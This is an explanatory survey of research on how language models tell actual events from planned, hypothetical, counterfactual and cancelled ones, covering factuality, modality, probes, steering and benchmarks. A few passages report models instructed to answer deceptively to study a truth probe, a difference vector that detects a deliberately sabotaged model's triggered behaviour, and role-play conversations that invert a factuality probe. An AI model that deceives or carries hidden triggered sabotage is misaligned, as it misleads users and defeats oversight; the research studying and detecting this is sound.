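# How language models tell actual events from planned, hypothetical, counterfactual and cancelled ones

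## What separates an actual event from a planned, supposed or cancelled one

A text can mention an event without reporting that it took place. News stories, medical notes, contracts and software logs often mention things that people planned, expected, supposed for the sake of argument or called off, and a reader who assumes they all happened will misunderstand what took place. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, have to make the same distinction whenever they answer a question about a document or act on one. Linguists have studied this distinction for decades, but research on what happens inside a model when it makes the distinction, or fails to, is newer. Following that research takes some vocabulary from linguistics, a little philosophy and a few laboratory methods.

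Suppose a team looks after a database on an old server, and there is talk of moving it to a new one. A reader wants to know where the database is now.

| Sentence | What the reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| The team moved the database on Friday. | It is on the new server, unless somebody has moved it back since. |
| The team planned to move the database on Friday. | Open. With no other news, the old server is the safer guess. |
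| The team was moving the database on Friday. | Work had begun. The database may be on either server, or partly on both. |
| The team might have moved the database on Friday. | Open. Either the writer does not know, or the team had the chance and let it pass. |
| The team would have moved the database on Friday if the backup had worked. | Very probably the backup failed and no move took place on Friday. |
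| The team cancelled Friday's move. | It is on the old server, as far as that move goes. |

Some of these answers depend on more than the wording. *Planned to* often implies that the plan fell through, since a writer who knew the move had happened would normally report it, but a writer can also say "planned to move it on Friday, and did." The *would have* sentence doesn't rule out a move on Saturday. A cancelled move and a move nobody thought of both leave the database where it was, but before the cancellation someone may have booked the downtime, warned the users and copied half the files.

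*Event status* is whether a text presents an event as actual, planned, hypothetical, counterfactual, cancelled or undetermined. A *hypothetical* event is one the writer supposes for the sake of argument, without committing to whether it is actual. A *counterfactual* event is one the writer supposes while taking it to be false. Readers work out an event's status from two kinds of information that linguists distinguish, factuality and modality.

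### Whether it happened, and why it might not have

*Factuality* is how far a text commits its author, or someone it quotes, to an event having happened. *Are You Sure That This Happened?* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2012) defines it as a combination of certainty (certain, probable or possible) and polarity (positive or negative). "The team moved the database" is certain and positive, "the team did not move it" is certain and negative, and "the team may have moved it" is possible and positive. The definition concerns how the writer presents the event, so a sentence's factuality is the same even if the writer is mistaken or lying.

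Verbs that take another event as their object often show whether that event happened. If the team *managed* to move the database, it moved. If something *prevented* the team from moving it, it did not. *Think* and *speculate* lower the certainty, while *want*, *offer* and *propose* give no information either way. These cues also interact. "The manager allowed the contractor to move the database" normally implies a move, "the manager refused to allow it" implies none, and "the manager may refuse to allow it" leaves the matter open, though *allow* is the verb closest to the move in all three. Saurí and Pustejovsky use similar sentences, about airline passengers and duty-free drinks, to argue that a reader can neither rely on the nearest cue nor simply add the cues up.

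Factuality is a property of individual events, and a sentence can describe several. In "The team cancelled the move because the backup failed", the move did not happen but the backup failure did. Factuality also depends on whose commitment is being considered. In "the contractor says the team moved the database", the contractor, not the author, vouches for the move.

*Modality* is the part of meaning that concerns what may, must, could or should be, as opposed to what is. *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (Pyatkin, Sadde and colleagues, 2021) divides it into two branches. The first covers priorities, where an event is required by a rule, wanted by somebody, or part of a plan. The second covers plausibility, which may rest on what the speaker knows, how the world works, or what an agent is able to do. For example, a writer might say that a team *ought to*, *wants to*, *aims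 to* or *is likely to* move a database. All four leave open whether the move happens, but for different reasons, and the reason affects what a reader should expect next. People usually carry out a plan unless something gets in the way, but they are less likely to act on a wish.

That is the difference between the two notions. Factuality says whether the event happened (according to the text), and modality says why the text presents it as something that might not be actual. Rovera, Cristoforetti and Tonelli (2025), in *ModaFact*, a collection of Italian sentences with labels for both, illustrate it with a ship carrying 65 migrants. The ship landed; the ship had to land; the captain declared an intention to land. In the Italian, the first two versions commit the writer to a landing, and the second adds that necessity lay behind it. The captain's declaration carries modality as well, this time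 that of a will, and commits the writer to no landing at all. (English is looser here: one can say that a ship had to land but the port turned it away.)

Factuality and modality are related, but neither determines the other. A word like *may* expresses modality and also lowers certainty, and Saurí and Pustejovsky tie certainty to the branch of modality that concerns knowledge, so Pyatkin and colleagues go a bit too far in calling factuality and modality "completely orthogonal". Still, "she was able to reach the shore" usually implies that she got there, while "she is able to reach the shore" does not, even though both express ability.

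The words "factuality" and "counterfactual" have different meanings in different research fields. Rovera and colleagues complain that much recent work on language models uses "factuality" to mean that a model's output is correct about the world, which is different from what a text commits its author to. They use "counterfactual" for any past or present event that a text flatly denies, such as "the team did not move the database". That sentence contains no counterfactual in the sense defined above, because nobody is supposing anything.

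### Possible worlds

Philosophers use *possible worlds* to make these distinctions sharper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) defines a possible world as a maximally specific way the world could have been, with every detail settled, down to which server holds the database. On a common view of information, a person who doesn't know how things stand has many candidates for the actual world, and learning something rules some of them out. Seeing rain through the window, for example, rules out all the worlds with fine weather.

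"The team moved the database on Friday" rules out every possible world without a Friday move. "The team planned to move it" rules out only the worlds where there was no such plan, so the move may or may not have happened. We can think of the plan as picking out the worlds where things go as intended, which may not include the actual world. Cancelling the plan means no longer aiming for those worlds, though it remains true that someone once did.

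"If the team moved the database, the logs are on the new server" asks the reader to set aside, only for a moment, the possibility that the team did not move the database. Such a sentence therefore normally commits its speaker to neither half, as Bijl de Vroe, Guillou and colleagues (2021) stress in *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction*. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, point out that when a text offers only a supposition, the right response to a plain question about the facts is that the text does not give the answer. A model asked where the logs are should therefore decline to name a server.

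With a counterfactual, the reader has to look at worlds that are already off the list. The contrast shows up in ordinary speech. After "the team never moved the database", it sounds odd to go on "if they moved it, the logs are on the new server", and fine to go on "if they had moved it, the logs would be on the new server". But which of the discarded worlds count? There are some in which the backup works and the new server catches fire. The most popular answer among philosophers goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives it in this simplified form: "if A had been the case, C would have been" is true when C holds in all of the closest worlds where A holds, closeness being likeness to the actual world. The account explains an odd feature of such sentences, that an extra condition can flip them. If the backup had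 worked, the team would have moved the database; if the backup had worked and the new server had caught fire, it would not have. The fire takes us to worlds further off. (A rival account requires C in every relevant world where A holds, and puts the flip down to a change in which worlds count as relevant. The dispute is live.)

A *would have* sentence does not strictly entail that its condition was false. In the standard counterexample, a doctor says that if Jones had taken arsenic, Jones would have shown exactly these symptoms, and offers this as evidence that Jones did take arsenic. Some theorists still think that such sentences presuppose, in some weaker sense, that the condition is false. In the database example, "the backup failed" is therefore a very good inference from the fifth sentence in the table, but not a deduction. A fair test of a language model should not mark "probably still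 on the old server" as an error.

### Looking inside a model

A model that answers "the old server" may have worked out that the move was cancelled, only reacted to the word *cancelled*, or guessed. Researchers look at the model's internal computation to tell which of these happened.

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an *activation* for each token, which is a list of thousands of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The activation holds the information the model has extracted from the token and the text before it.

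A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To build one for event status, they would collect sentences about events that happened and events that people only planned, record the activation h at the end of each sentence, and fit ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples and g turns the result into a prediction. They would then test the probe on new sentences. High accuracy means that the property is *decodable*, which means the activations contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

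If every planned event in the examples comes with the word *planned*, the probe may only have learned to detect that word. A powerful enough probe can also find patterns in noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, recommends keeping probes simple and, as a control, training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. It also warns that a probe's failure does not show that the information is missing, since the model may store it in a form that the probe cannot read.

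A *difference vector* is even simpler. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one in *Is This Just Fantasy?* to study how models separate probable events from improbable, impossible and nonsensical ones. They took pairs of sentences that differ in little except the category, such as baking a cake inside a freezer and baking one inside a sigh. They ran each sentence through the model, took the activation at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence, and subtracted one activation from the other. The average of these differences over many pairs is the difference vector, a direction in the activation space. To classify a new pair, they measured how far each sentence's activation extends along that direction and compared the two numbers. They chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly holding some pairs back and checking which layer did best on them.

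The models were GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 in various sizes, all small by the standards of 2026. The categories concern how plausible an event is, not whether a text reports it as having happened. The same method can still be applied to "moved" and "planned to move", with the same risk of picking up on vocabulary rather than meaning. Lepori and colleagues tested for this with sentences that use the same words in a different order, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher.

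Probes and difference vectors only read activations, whereas an *intervention* changes them while the model is running to test whether the output also changes. Barez and colleagues describe three kinds. The crudest is removal, which replaces the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, where w is a probe's direction. This deletes the component of h along w, and the model then continues running. If it starts confusing planned moves with finished ones, it was probably relying on the deleted information, though the deletion may have removed other information too. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because it may also hold it elsewhere.

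*Patching* copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. An experimenter runs the model on "the team moved the database" and saves the part of the activation that seems to carry the event's status, then pastes it into a run on "the team planned to move the database". If the model now answers that the database is on the new server, the pasted part was enough to change the answer. *Steering* adds a multiple of a difference vector to the activation, h + αv, and checks whether the output shifts as expected. A consistent shift is evidence that the vector's direction influences behaviour, though the rest of the mechanism may remain unknown. Too large a multiple produces incoherent text, so a careful experiment also checks that the output still makes sense.

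### Represented, used, kept

The claim that a model "knows" the database move was cancelled could mean any of three things. It could mean that the model represents the cancellation, so that its activations differ from those for a move that went ahead. It could mean that the model uses that difference when it answers a question about the database. Or it could mean that the model keeps the difference as more text arrives, so that forty messages later it still treats the database as being on the old server.

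People easily assume that a model uses the information it represents, which has been a known problem for years. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the disconnect between the probe and the original model. Because researchers train the probe separately, the model may not rely on the patterns that the probe finds. Some information in an activation may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers.

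Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what affects the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false, and used an existing truth probe that works in this setting. They then split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many components, few of them active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that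 ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% and mainly disturbed the probe's output, while deleting random features flipped 1%.

The 27% figure is the best case. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12% of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%, a much smaller gap. The probe's direction as a whole did influence the model's answers, so the finding is only that the components a probe relies on most need not be the ones that influence those answers.

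A model can also use information that a probe can barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that stood for the objects flipped predictions, although probes could recover little of the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. A researcher using only probes would therefore have looked for the mechanism in the last layer instead of the middle ones.

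Probes can still be useful for monitoring, since a monitor that flags suspicious activity needs a reliable signal but not an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a simple difference vector that picked out the triggered behaviour of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. For event status, though, the usual concern is whether the model will act as if the move had happened. Testing this requires interventions, or at least behavioural tests that rule out shortcuts to the right answer. One shortcut is to use *parametric knowledge*, which is what a model has stored in its weights from training, as opposed to the information in its current input. Basmov and colleagues blocked this shortcut by writing their test passages about invented things, so that a model could not answer from memory.

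Whether a model keeps a status is the hardest of the three to study, because the measure may change along with the thing it measures. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google. They fitted a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything in reverse. Within a few exchanges, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe might only have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a more robust one with opposite-day examples in its training data. They then replayed longer conversations to the model, including one about whether it was conscious and one in which it ended up describing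 itself as a god.

Readings for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions the conversation had touched on inverted. It made no difference that another model had written the script. A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect.

This could be because the model came to treat different claims as factual while playing the role the conversation suggests, which is the interpretation the researchers lean towards, or because the direction stopped meaning "factual" partway through. The readings alone cannot show which explanation is right. Lampinen and colleagues warn against assuming that a direction keeps one meaning throughout a conversation, and steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points. Their conversations were role-play, chosen to push the model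 hard, so they are not evidence that a model will lose track of a cancelled database move in the middle of an ordinary project log. Still, a probe fitted to single sentences needs to be checked again at message forty before anyone trusts its readings there.

This kind of work requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers do it on open models like Gemma and Llama. The strongest commercial models of 2026 are far more capable, and anyone can test their answers, but their developers control access to the activations. A failure in a model with nine billion parameters doesn't show that bigger models fail too, but it is a reason to run the same test on one.

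## Judging from a text whether an event happened

Event factuality prediction is the task of judging whether an event happened from the sentence that mentions it. Researchers have built programs to do this since at least 2006, partly because anyone compiling a database of events from news text needs to identify and leave out those that didn't happen. The task is also the simplest test of whether a language model detects an event's status, since most of the evidence is usually in a single sentence.

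Many researchers give the answer as a number from +3 (the event certainly happened) to −3 (it certainly did not). "The team moved the database" belongs near +3, "the team never moved the database" near −3, and "the team may have moved the database" somewhere in the middle. Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, used this scale for an enlarged version of It Happened, a collection of English web text with factuality scores. For each event, two people said whether, according to the author, it had already happened or was happening now, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Rudinger and colleagues multiplied the average confidence by ¾ and made the result negative if the answer was no. A fully confident "yes" gives +3, and a "no" with a confidence of 2 gives −1.5.

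The scale doesn't separate planned events from cancelled ones, which would take a further label. The annotators had instructions to mark future events as not having happened, so events under *will* average −1.88, lower than events under *could* (−1.03). A move that everyone expects next Friday therefore falls at the same end of the scale as a move that somebody called off.

### Whose commitment

It Happened covers only the author's commitment. FactBank (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009), a collection of news stories, also covers the commitments of the people and organisations that a story quotes. The sentence "Reuters says the minister denied signing the treaty" mentions three events, and the right label for each depends on whose view we want.

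| Event | The author | Reuters | The minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters says something | Certainly happened | – | – |
| The minister denies signing | Undetermined | Certainly happened | – |
| The minister signs the treaty | Undetermined | Undetermined | Certainly did not happen |

The author asserts only that Reuters reported the minister's denial. Reuters asserts that the minister denied the signing, but takes no position on whether it happened. Only the minister says the signing did not happen, and that claim reaches the reader through Reuters and then the author. A program that gave the signing the single label "did not happen" would attribute the minister's claim to the author.

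Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, break the task into three steps: find the sources that the text quotes, link each source to the events it takes a position on, and label each event from that source's point of view. A human reader will often judge the source as well as the sentence, reasoning that Reuters is usually reliable, so the minister probably did deny it. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) recounts how other researchers added judgements of this kind to FactBank by asking annotators whether they themselves believed that the event had happened or would happen.

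The distinction is useful when several AI agents work together. An agent that writes "the other agent says the tests passed" has not claimed that the tests passed. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automatic checker that missed this difference and blamed agents for errors they had only passed on.

### Verbs that settle the matter

Often a single verb decides whether an event happened, and putting *not* in front of that verb shows what kind of verb it is.

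| Sentence | Did the team move the database? | And if we negate the main verb? |
|---|---|---|
| The team managed to move the database. | Yes | No |
| The team failed to move the database. | No | Yes |
| The team forgot to move the database. | No | Yes |
| The team attempted to move the database. | Open | No |
| The manager knows that the team moved the database. | Yes | Yes |
| The manager forgot that the team moved the database. | Yes | Yes |
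| The manager doubts that the team moved the database. | Open | Open |

*Manage*, *fail* and *forget to* are *implicative* verbs, which imply that the event did or didn't happen, and negation reverses the implication. *Know* and *forget that* are *factive* verbs. An author who uses them takes the move for granted, even when writing that the manager doesn't know about it or hasn't forgotten it. *Doubt* and *think* are *non-factive* verbs, which report somebody's opinion without committing the author to it. (In "I doubt that the team moved the database", the doubter is the author, so the author leans towards no.) However, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that both language models and people tend to assume that what somebody "thinks" is false.

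*Forget* belongs to two groups, depending on whether *to* or *that* follows it, so a program can't just look verbs up in a list. It also has to combine what the verbs in a sentence imply. Rudinger and colleagues describe a 2006 algorithm that stores what each verb implies when affirmed and when negated, then works inwards from the outermost verb. In "the team did not fail to remember to move the database", the negated *fail* implies that the team remembered. Remembering to do something implies doing it, so the team moved the database.

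The scores that people gave in It Happened only partly follow this logic. Events after *manage to* average 2.78 and events after *try to* average −0.24, roughly as expected. But *forget to* averages −1.18, while *plan to* and *hope to* average −2.42 and −2.49. Strictly, forgetting to do something means it didn't happen, while planning or hoping to do it leaves the question open, so *forget to* should score lowest of the three. The rule about future events probably explains the very low scores for plans and hopes.

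A program can partly learn from raw text which verbs imply that an event happened. People write "I managed to finish yesterday" but "I hope to finish tomorrow". Rudinger and colleagues searched three billion sentences of web text and scored how often the tense of the first verb agreed with the time phrase. *Manage to* scored 0.97, *plan to* 0.20 and *hope to* 0.05. But *try to* scored 0.96, and trying doesn't guarantee success. The score separates verbs used about the past from verbs used about the future, which is close to, but not the same as, showing whether the event happened.

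### The labelled collections

Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the largest collection, *MAVEN-FACT*, by adding factuality labels to an existing set of documents. To save money, they had GPT-3.5 sort the training events first. It classed 16,950 as plain facts, and human annotators labelled the rest and all the test events. For events that a text denies or presents as only possible, the annotators also marked the words that show this, such as *may*.

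| Collection | Size | Labels | Whose commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBank (2009) | 13,460 events in 208 documents, by Li and colleagues' count | Certain, probable or possible, each positive or negative; or undetermined | The author and quoted sources |
| It Happened (2018 version) | 27,289 events | A number from −3 to +3 | The author |
| MAVEN-Fact (2024) | 112,276 events in 4,480 documents | Certain or possible, each positive or negative; or undetermined | No separate labels for quoted sources |

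In MAVEN-Fact, 94% of events are labelled certain and positive, compared with 58% in FactBank. Undetermined events make up about a third of FactBank but only 0.3% of MAVEN-Fact. Genre may account for some of that gap, but a hundredfold difference suggests that the two teams of annotators also used different criteria for that label. A program that does well on one collection may therefore do badly on the other, even if its interpretations are sound.

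A program can also score well on a lopsided collection by always giving the same answer. One that always answers +3 is off by an average of only 0.8 points on FactBank, but by 2.26 on It Happened, which contains emails, reviews and online questions as well as reports. Rudinger and colleagues' programs were LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence word by word. Their scores had a correlation with the human scores of up to 0.86 on FactBank and up to 0.77 on It Happened. An earlier system built partly on hand-written rules had reached 0.71 on FactBank. Giving the networks lists of 92 implicative and 95 factive verbs made little difference overall, perhaps because they had already learned most of this information from the examples. Among the 50 worst errors, Rudinger and colleagues found 16 sentences with grammatical mistakes, 13 wrong human labels and 12 future events.

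### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Researchers can *fine-tune* a small language model for this task by training it further on thousands of labelled sentences, or they can *prompt* a large one by describing the labels and asking for an answer.

On MAVEN-Fact, the best fine-tuned model did slightly better than GPT-4. Li and colleagues scored each of the five labels by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a program finds most of the events with that label and is usually right when it assigns it. They then averaged the five scores equally, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The fine-tuned model, based on BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 47.6. GPT-4, with five examples and step-by-step reasoning, scored 42.8. Both did very well on certain, positive events (96 for BERT and 95 for GPT-4) and much worse on the rest. BERT scored 60 on events that the text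 denies, against 43 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 was slightly ahead on possible events, at 50 against 47. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a sample of 2,000 events, which can include only a few with the rarest labels, so I wouldn't conclude much from the five-point gap in the averages.

Li and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps large models significantly. Their figures bear this out for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B did worse with it. They also had the models name the words behind each label. GPT-4 scored 42.5 on the labels for denied and possible events but only 19.5 on the words, so it often gave the right label without pointing to the right evidence. (The scoring demanded an exact match, which makes the second figure look somewhat worse than it is.)

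On FactBank, by contrast, some large models given instructions but no examples beat the best fine-tuned model. Murzaku and Rambow tested seven large models this way and counted an answer as correct only if the source, the event and the label all matched. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, scored 72.0, against 69.5 for the best fine-tuned model. On the author's commitments alone, OpenAI's o1 did best, with 78.9 against 76.6. Both large models relied on a small fine-tuned model to find the events. Without it, R1 dropped to 66.1 and o1 to 73.2 on the same measures. This made an even larger difference on Rovera and colleagues' Italian collection, where R1 scored 63.6 with the events found for it, just below a fine-tuned model's 64.4, and 38.6 without.

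For quoted sources, no model scored above 25.3. R1 had more trouble finding events and attributing them to the right source than judging their factuality. Among its mistakes, Murzaku and Rambow counted 123 wrong sources, 77 missed events, 73 words wrongly taken for events and 53 wrong factuality labels. R1 often named the author instead of the quoted source, or failed to work out what a pronoun such as *it* referred to. Unfamiliar naming conventions should explain little of this, because they converted the models' source names to FactBank's format before scoring. These scores, from February 2025, appear to be the latest on FactBank, and newer models have since replaced all seven.

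Simpler tests don't require models to find events and sources. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave models two sentences and asked whether the first made the second true, false or neither. "I hope the princess has given birth to a boy" doesn't justify the conclusion that someone has given birth. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 drew that kind of conclusion in 97% of cases, while people never did. When the first sentence contained a word like *allegedly* or *supposedly*, the same model still treated the event as a fact 61% of the time.

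Much newer models do respond to the difference between a statement and a report. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how probable a conclusion was, then gave them one more sentence that should raise or lower the estimate. The sentence was presented half the time as something the model had learned and half the time as something that "someone said". The 15 set-ups included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 13 of them, hearsay moved the estimate 2 to 9 percentage points less; the exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model. Hearsay also made some estimates move in the wrong direction more often, which caution alone would not explain. Jhang had no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether the models discount hearsay by a sensible amount.

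Models can also confuse what a source believes with what is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families with questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes. With *believe*, accuracy was 28 points lower when X was false than when it was true, and with *vaguely remember* it was 50 points lower. In many of their written reasoning steps, the models checked whether X was true, although this was irrelevant to the question. When told not to fact-check, the models could mostly do the task, and their accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for *believe* and similar verbs.

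### What exists after the sentence

Whether an event happened also affects what later sentences can refer to. After "Michael baked a cake", the next sentence can be "It was delicious", but after "Michael did not bake a cake", there is no cake for *it* to refer to. As the linguist Lauri Karttunen explained in 1976, a phrase like "a cake" normally introduces a *discourse referent*, which we can picture as an entry in the reader's list of things the text is about. Later words such as *it* or *the cake* refer to that entry. *Not*, *failed to*, *doubt that* and *want to* usually prevent the phrase from adding an entry, while *managed to* and *know that* allow it.

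There are exceptions. "Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote" makes sense if Mary overlooked a particular mistake. And "Michael wants to bake a cake" can be followed by "It will be the best thing at the picnic", though not by "It was the best thing at the picnic".

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, turned these contrasts into a test for GPT-2 and GPT-3. They paired "Michael baked a cake" with "Michael didn't bake a cake" and measured how probable the model found two continuations. One, R, refers to the cake ("and it was the best thing at the picnic"). The other, N, fits either sentence ("and it's not a big deal"). For each opening sentence C they calculated

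P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C)),

which should be higher when there is a cake. Dividing by both continuations guards against the possibility that one opening simply makes every particular continuation less likely. The models passed on almost all pairs with *not*, *want to* and *managed*/*failed*, and performed at chance on *know*/*doubt*, where people's answers were also mixed.

But a model could pass by learning that phrases like "it's not a big deal" tend to follow negative sentences. Schuster and Linzen therefore put two objects in one sentence, in which Mary finds a shirt while shopping but no hat. The next sentence can describe the shirt as blue, but not the hat. People got nearly all of these right, while GPT-3 did better than chance but much worse than people. Schuster and Linzen also made four versions of each item by swapping the nouns and the order of the clauses. GPT-3 got all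 four right only slightly more than half the time, though guessing would do so only about once in sixteen. The smallest GPT-2 model picked the same noun in all four versions for 52% of items, regardless of which object Mary had found.

When the models were free to continue a text in their own words, more than 20% of the continuations from GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 referred to something the text had never introduced as existing. For example, given a text in which Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 went on to describe the bag.

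Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, reanalysed these results and found that distance was part of the trouble, since the models did better when the object that exists came in the second clause, close to the continuation. They then tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and two later GPT models with sentences about dog owners. If neither John nor Mark owns a dog, "the dog is very cute" makes no sense, and all the models almost always preferred a context with one dog. The models did worse when John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too, so that "the dog" could be either. Most seemed not to detect that there were two dogs, and did better when the sentence said that Mark owned "a different dog".

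So simple negation was largely solved by 2024, at least for models like these, but double negation was not. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" implies that the farmer owned one. Yet Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, found that two Llama 3.1 models with eight billion parameters assigned a lower probability to a later mention of the cow after that sentence than after "the farmer didn't own a cow". Starting the next sentence with "in fact" improved most models' results on double negation. However, it also made all of them treat a later mention of the cow as more likely after "didn't own a cow" than after "owned a cow", while people's preferences didn't change.

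Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models depend on particular words, whereas people follow the structure of the sentence. That may be right, but their measure compares the probability of one continuation after two different openings, without the neutral continuation that Schuster and Linzen used as a safeguard. "In fact" naturally follows a denial, so the change could partly reflect how likely those two words are there, regardless of how the model interprets the cow.

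All these tests require the probability that a model assigns to a given text. OpenAI's interface did not provide it for newer models such as GPT-4o, so the two later studies used only older GPT models and open Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Researchers could instead ask a 2026 model directly which continuation makes sense, though Zhu and Frank caution that such answers may not reflect all of a model's knowledge.

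## How models represent whether an event is possible

Readers also judge a report by whether the event is possible. Most people would believe that someone moved a database overnight, but not that they did it by humming at it, however confident the wording. Lepori and colleagues sort events into four *modal categories* and illustrate them with ways to chill a drink.

| Category | Chilling a drink using… | Meaning |
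|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | Possible and commonplace |
| Improbable | snow | Possible but not commonplace |
| Impossible | fire | Breaks a law of nature, but might happen in a world with different laws |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | Makes no sense in any world, because yesterday is not something a person can use |

### Why sentence probability is a poor guide

A language model's basic output is a probability for each possible next token. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score for a whole sentence:

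log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

One way to check whether a model treats an event as possible is to compare the scores it gives to sentences describing possible and impossible events. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) did this with five models in *Event knowledge in large language models*. The largest was MPT, with 30 billion parameters. When swapping the nouns in a sentence like "the teacher bought the laptop" made the event impossible, the models scored the sensible version higher in 93% to 98% of pairs. When the swap made the event merely unlikely, as in "the boy tutored the nanny", they scored the likelier version higher in only 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people's average ratings.

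The scores also depended heavily on the individual words. A model that gave "the nanny tutored the boy" a high score tended to give the reversed sentence a high score too, while people's ratings of the two versions showed no such link. Another problem is that writers seldom mention ordinary events. Few people would write that they chilled a drink with ice, but they might well mention using snow. Kauf and colleagues suggest that this *reporting bias* makes likely and unlikely events hard to tell apart from text alone, whereas impossible events hardly appear in text at all.

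Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made the test harder by choosing misleading words. They ended sentences like "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…" with either *guest*, which is odd but possible, or *medication*, which is impossible but fits the topic. Every model tested on such pairs, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, assigned the impossible ending a higher probability at least half the time. Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family (14 million to 12 billion parameters), accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance during training, though it generally improved on the easier comparisons.

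These predictions came from models with no training as assistants, so we can't infer from them how a chatbot would answer if asked whether medication can discover a cure. However, Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found that sentence probability tracked plausibility more reliably than answers to direct questions did, even in models tuned to follow instructions. Topic and word frequency also affect sentence probability, so it isn't a pure measure of plausibility.

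### Modal difference vectors

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues found that simple probes could separate plausible from implausible sentences in the middle and late layers, although a probe trained on impossible events did worse on merely unlikely ones. Lepori and colleagues later looked for a clearer signal in the activations, using difference vectors instead of probes. They averaged these vectors over pairs of sentences, such as one about chilling a drink using ice and one about chilling it using fire. To classify a new pair, they compared the sentences' *projections*, or how far each sentence's activation extends along the vector.

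They did this separately for each pair of the four categories, so each model has six *modal difference vectors*. The method does not assume that the categories lie along a single scale.

The sentences they used to build the vectors appear about equally often in text across the four categories, according to an earlier estimate, so frequency alone should not distinguish the categories. They then tested the vectors on three other collections. One has events that are impossible because of biology rather than physics, such as someone about to be born with two wings. Another has Kauf and colleagues' sentences about teachers and laptops. The third has misleading pairs like those Michaelov and colleagues used, in which either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research.

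For comparison, Lepori and colleagues also classified the sentences by their probability, by random directions, and by principal components (the directions along which a model's activations vary most on ordinary text). They averaged the results over the five models with at least two billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The modal difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pairing of categories. They were also reliable on the misleading pairs, where sentence probability was systematically wrong.

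This only partly answers the earlier doubt, because the researchers use "impossible" differently. Kauf and colleagues, like Michaelov and colleagues, call it impossible for a laptop to buy a teacher, but Lepori and colleagues call it inconceivable, since only a living thing can buy something. Two of the three new collections therefore test whether a model can recognise nonsense, and only the one with the wings example tests whether it can tell improbable events from impossible ones. Brown University's announcement of the research, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, reports roughly 85% accuracy on that distinction.

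The vectors from the six models below two billion parameters were less accurate than those from the larger models, and for probable and inconceivable events they did worse than sentence probability. Size may not be the only reason, since four of the six are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and was trained on older data. The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, which is still much smaller than current models, some of which have more than a trillion.

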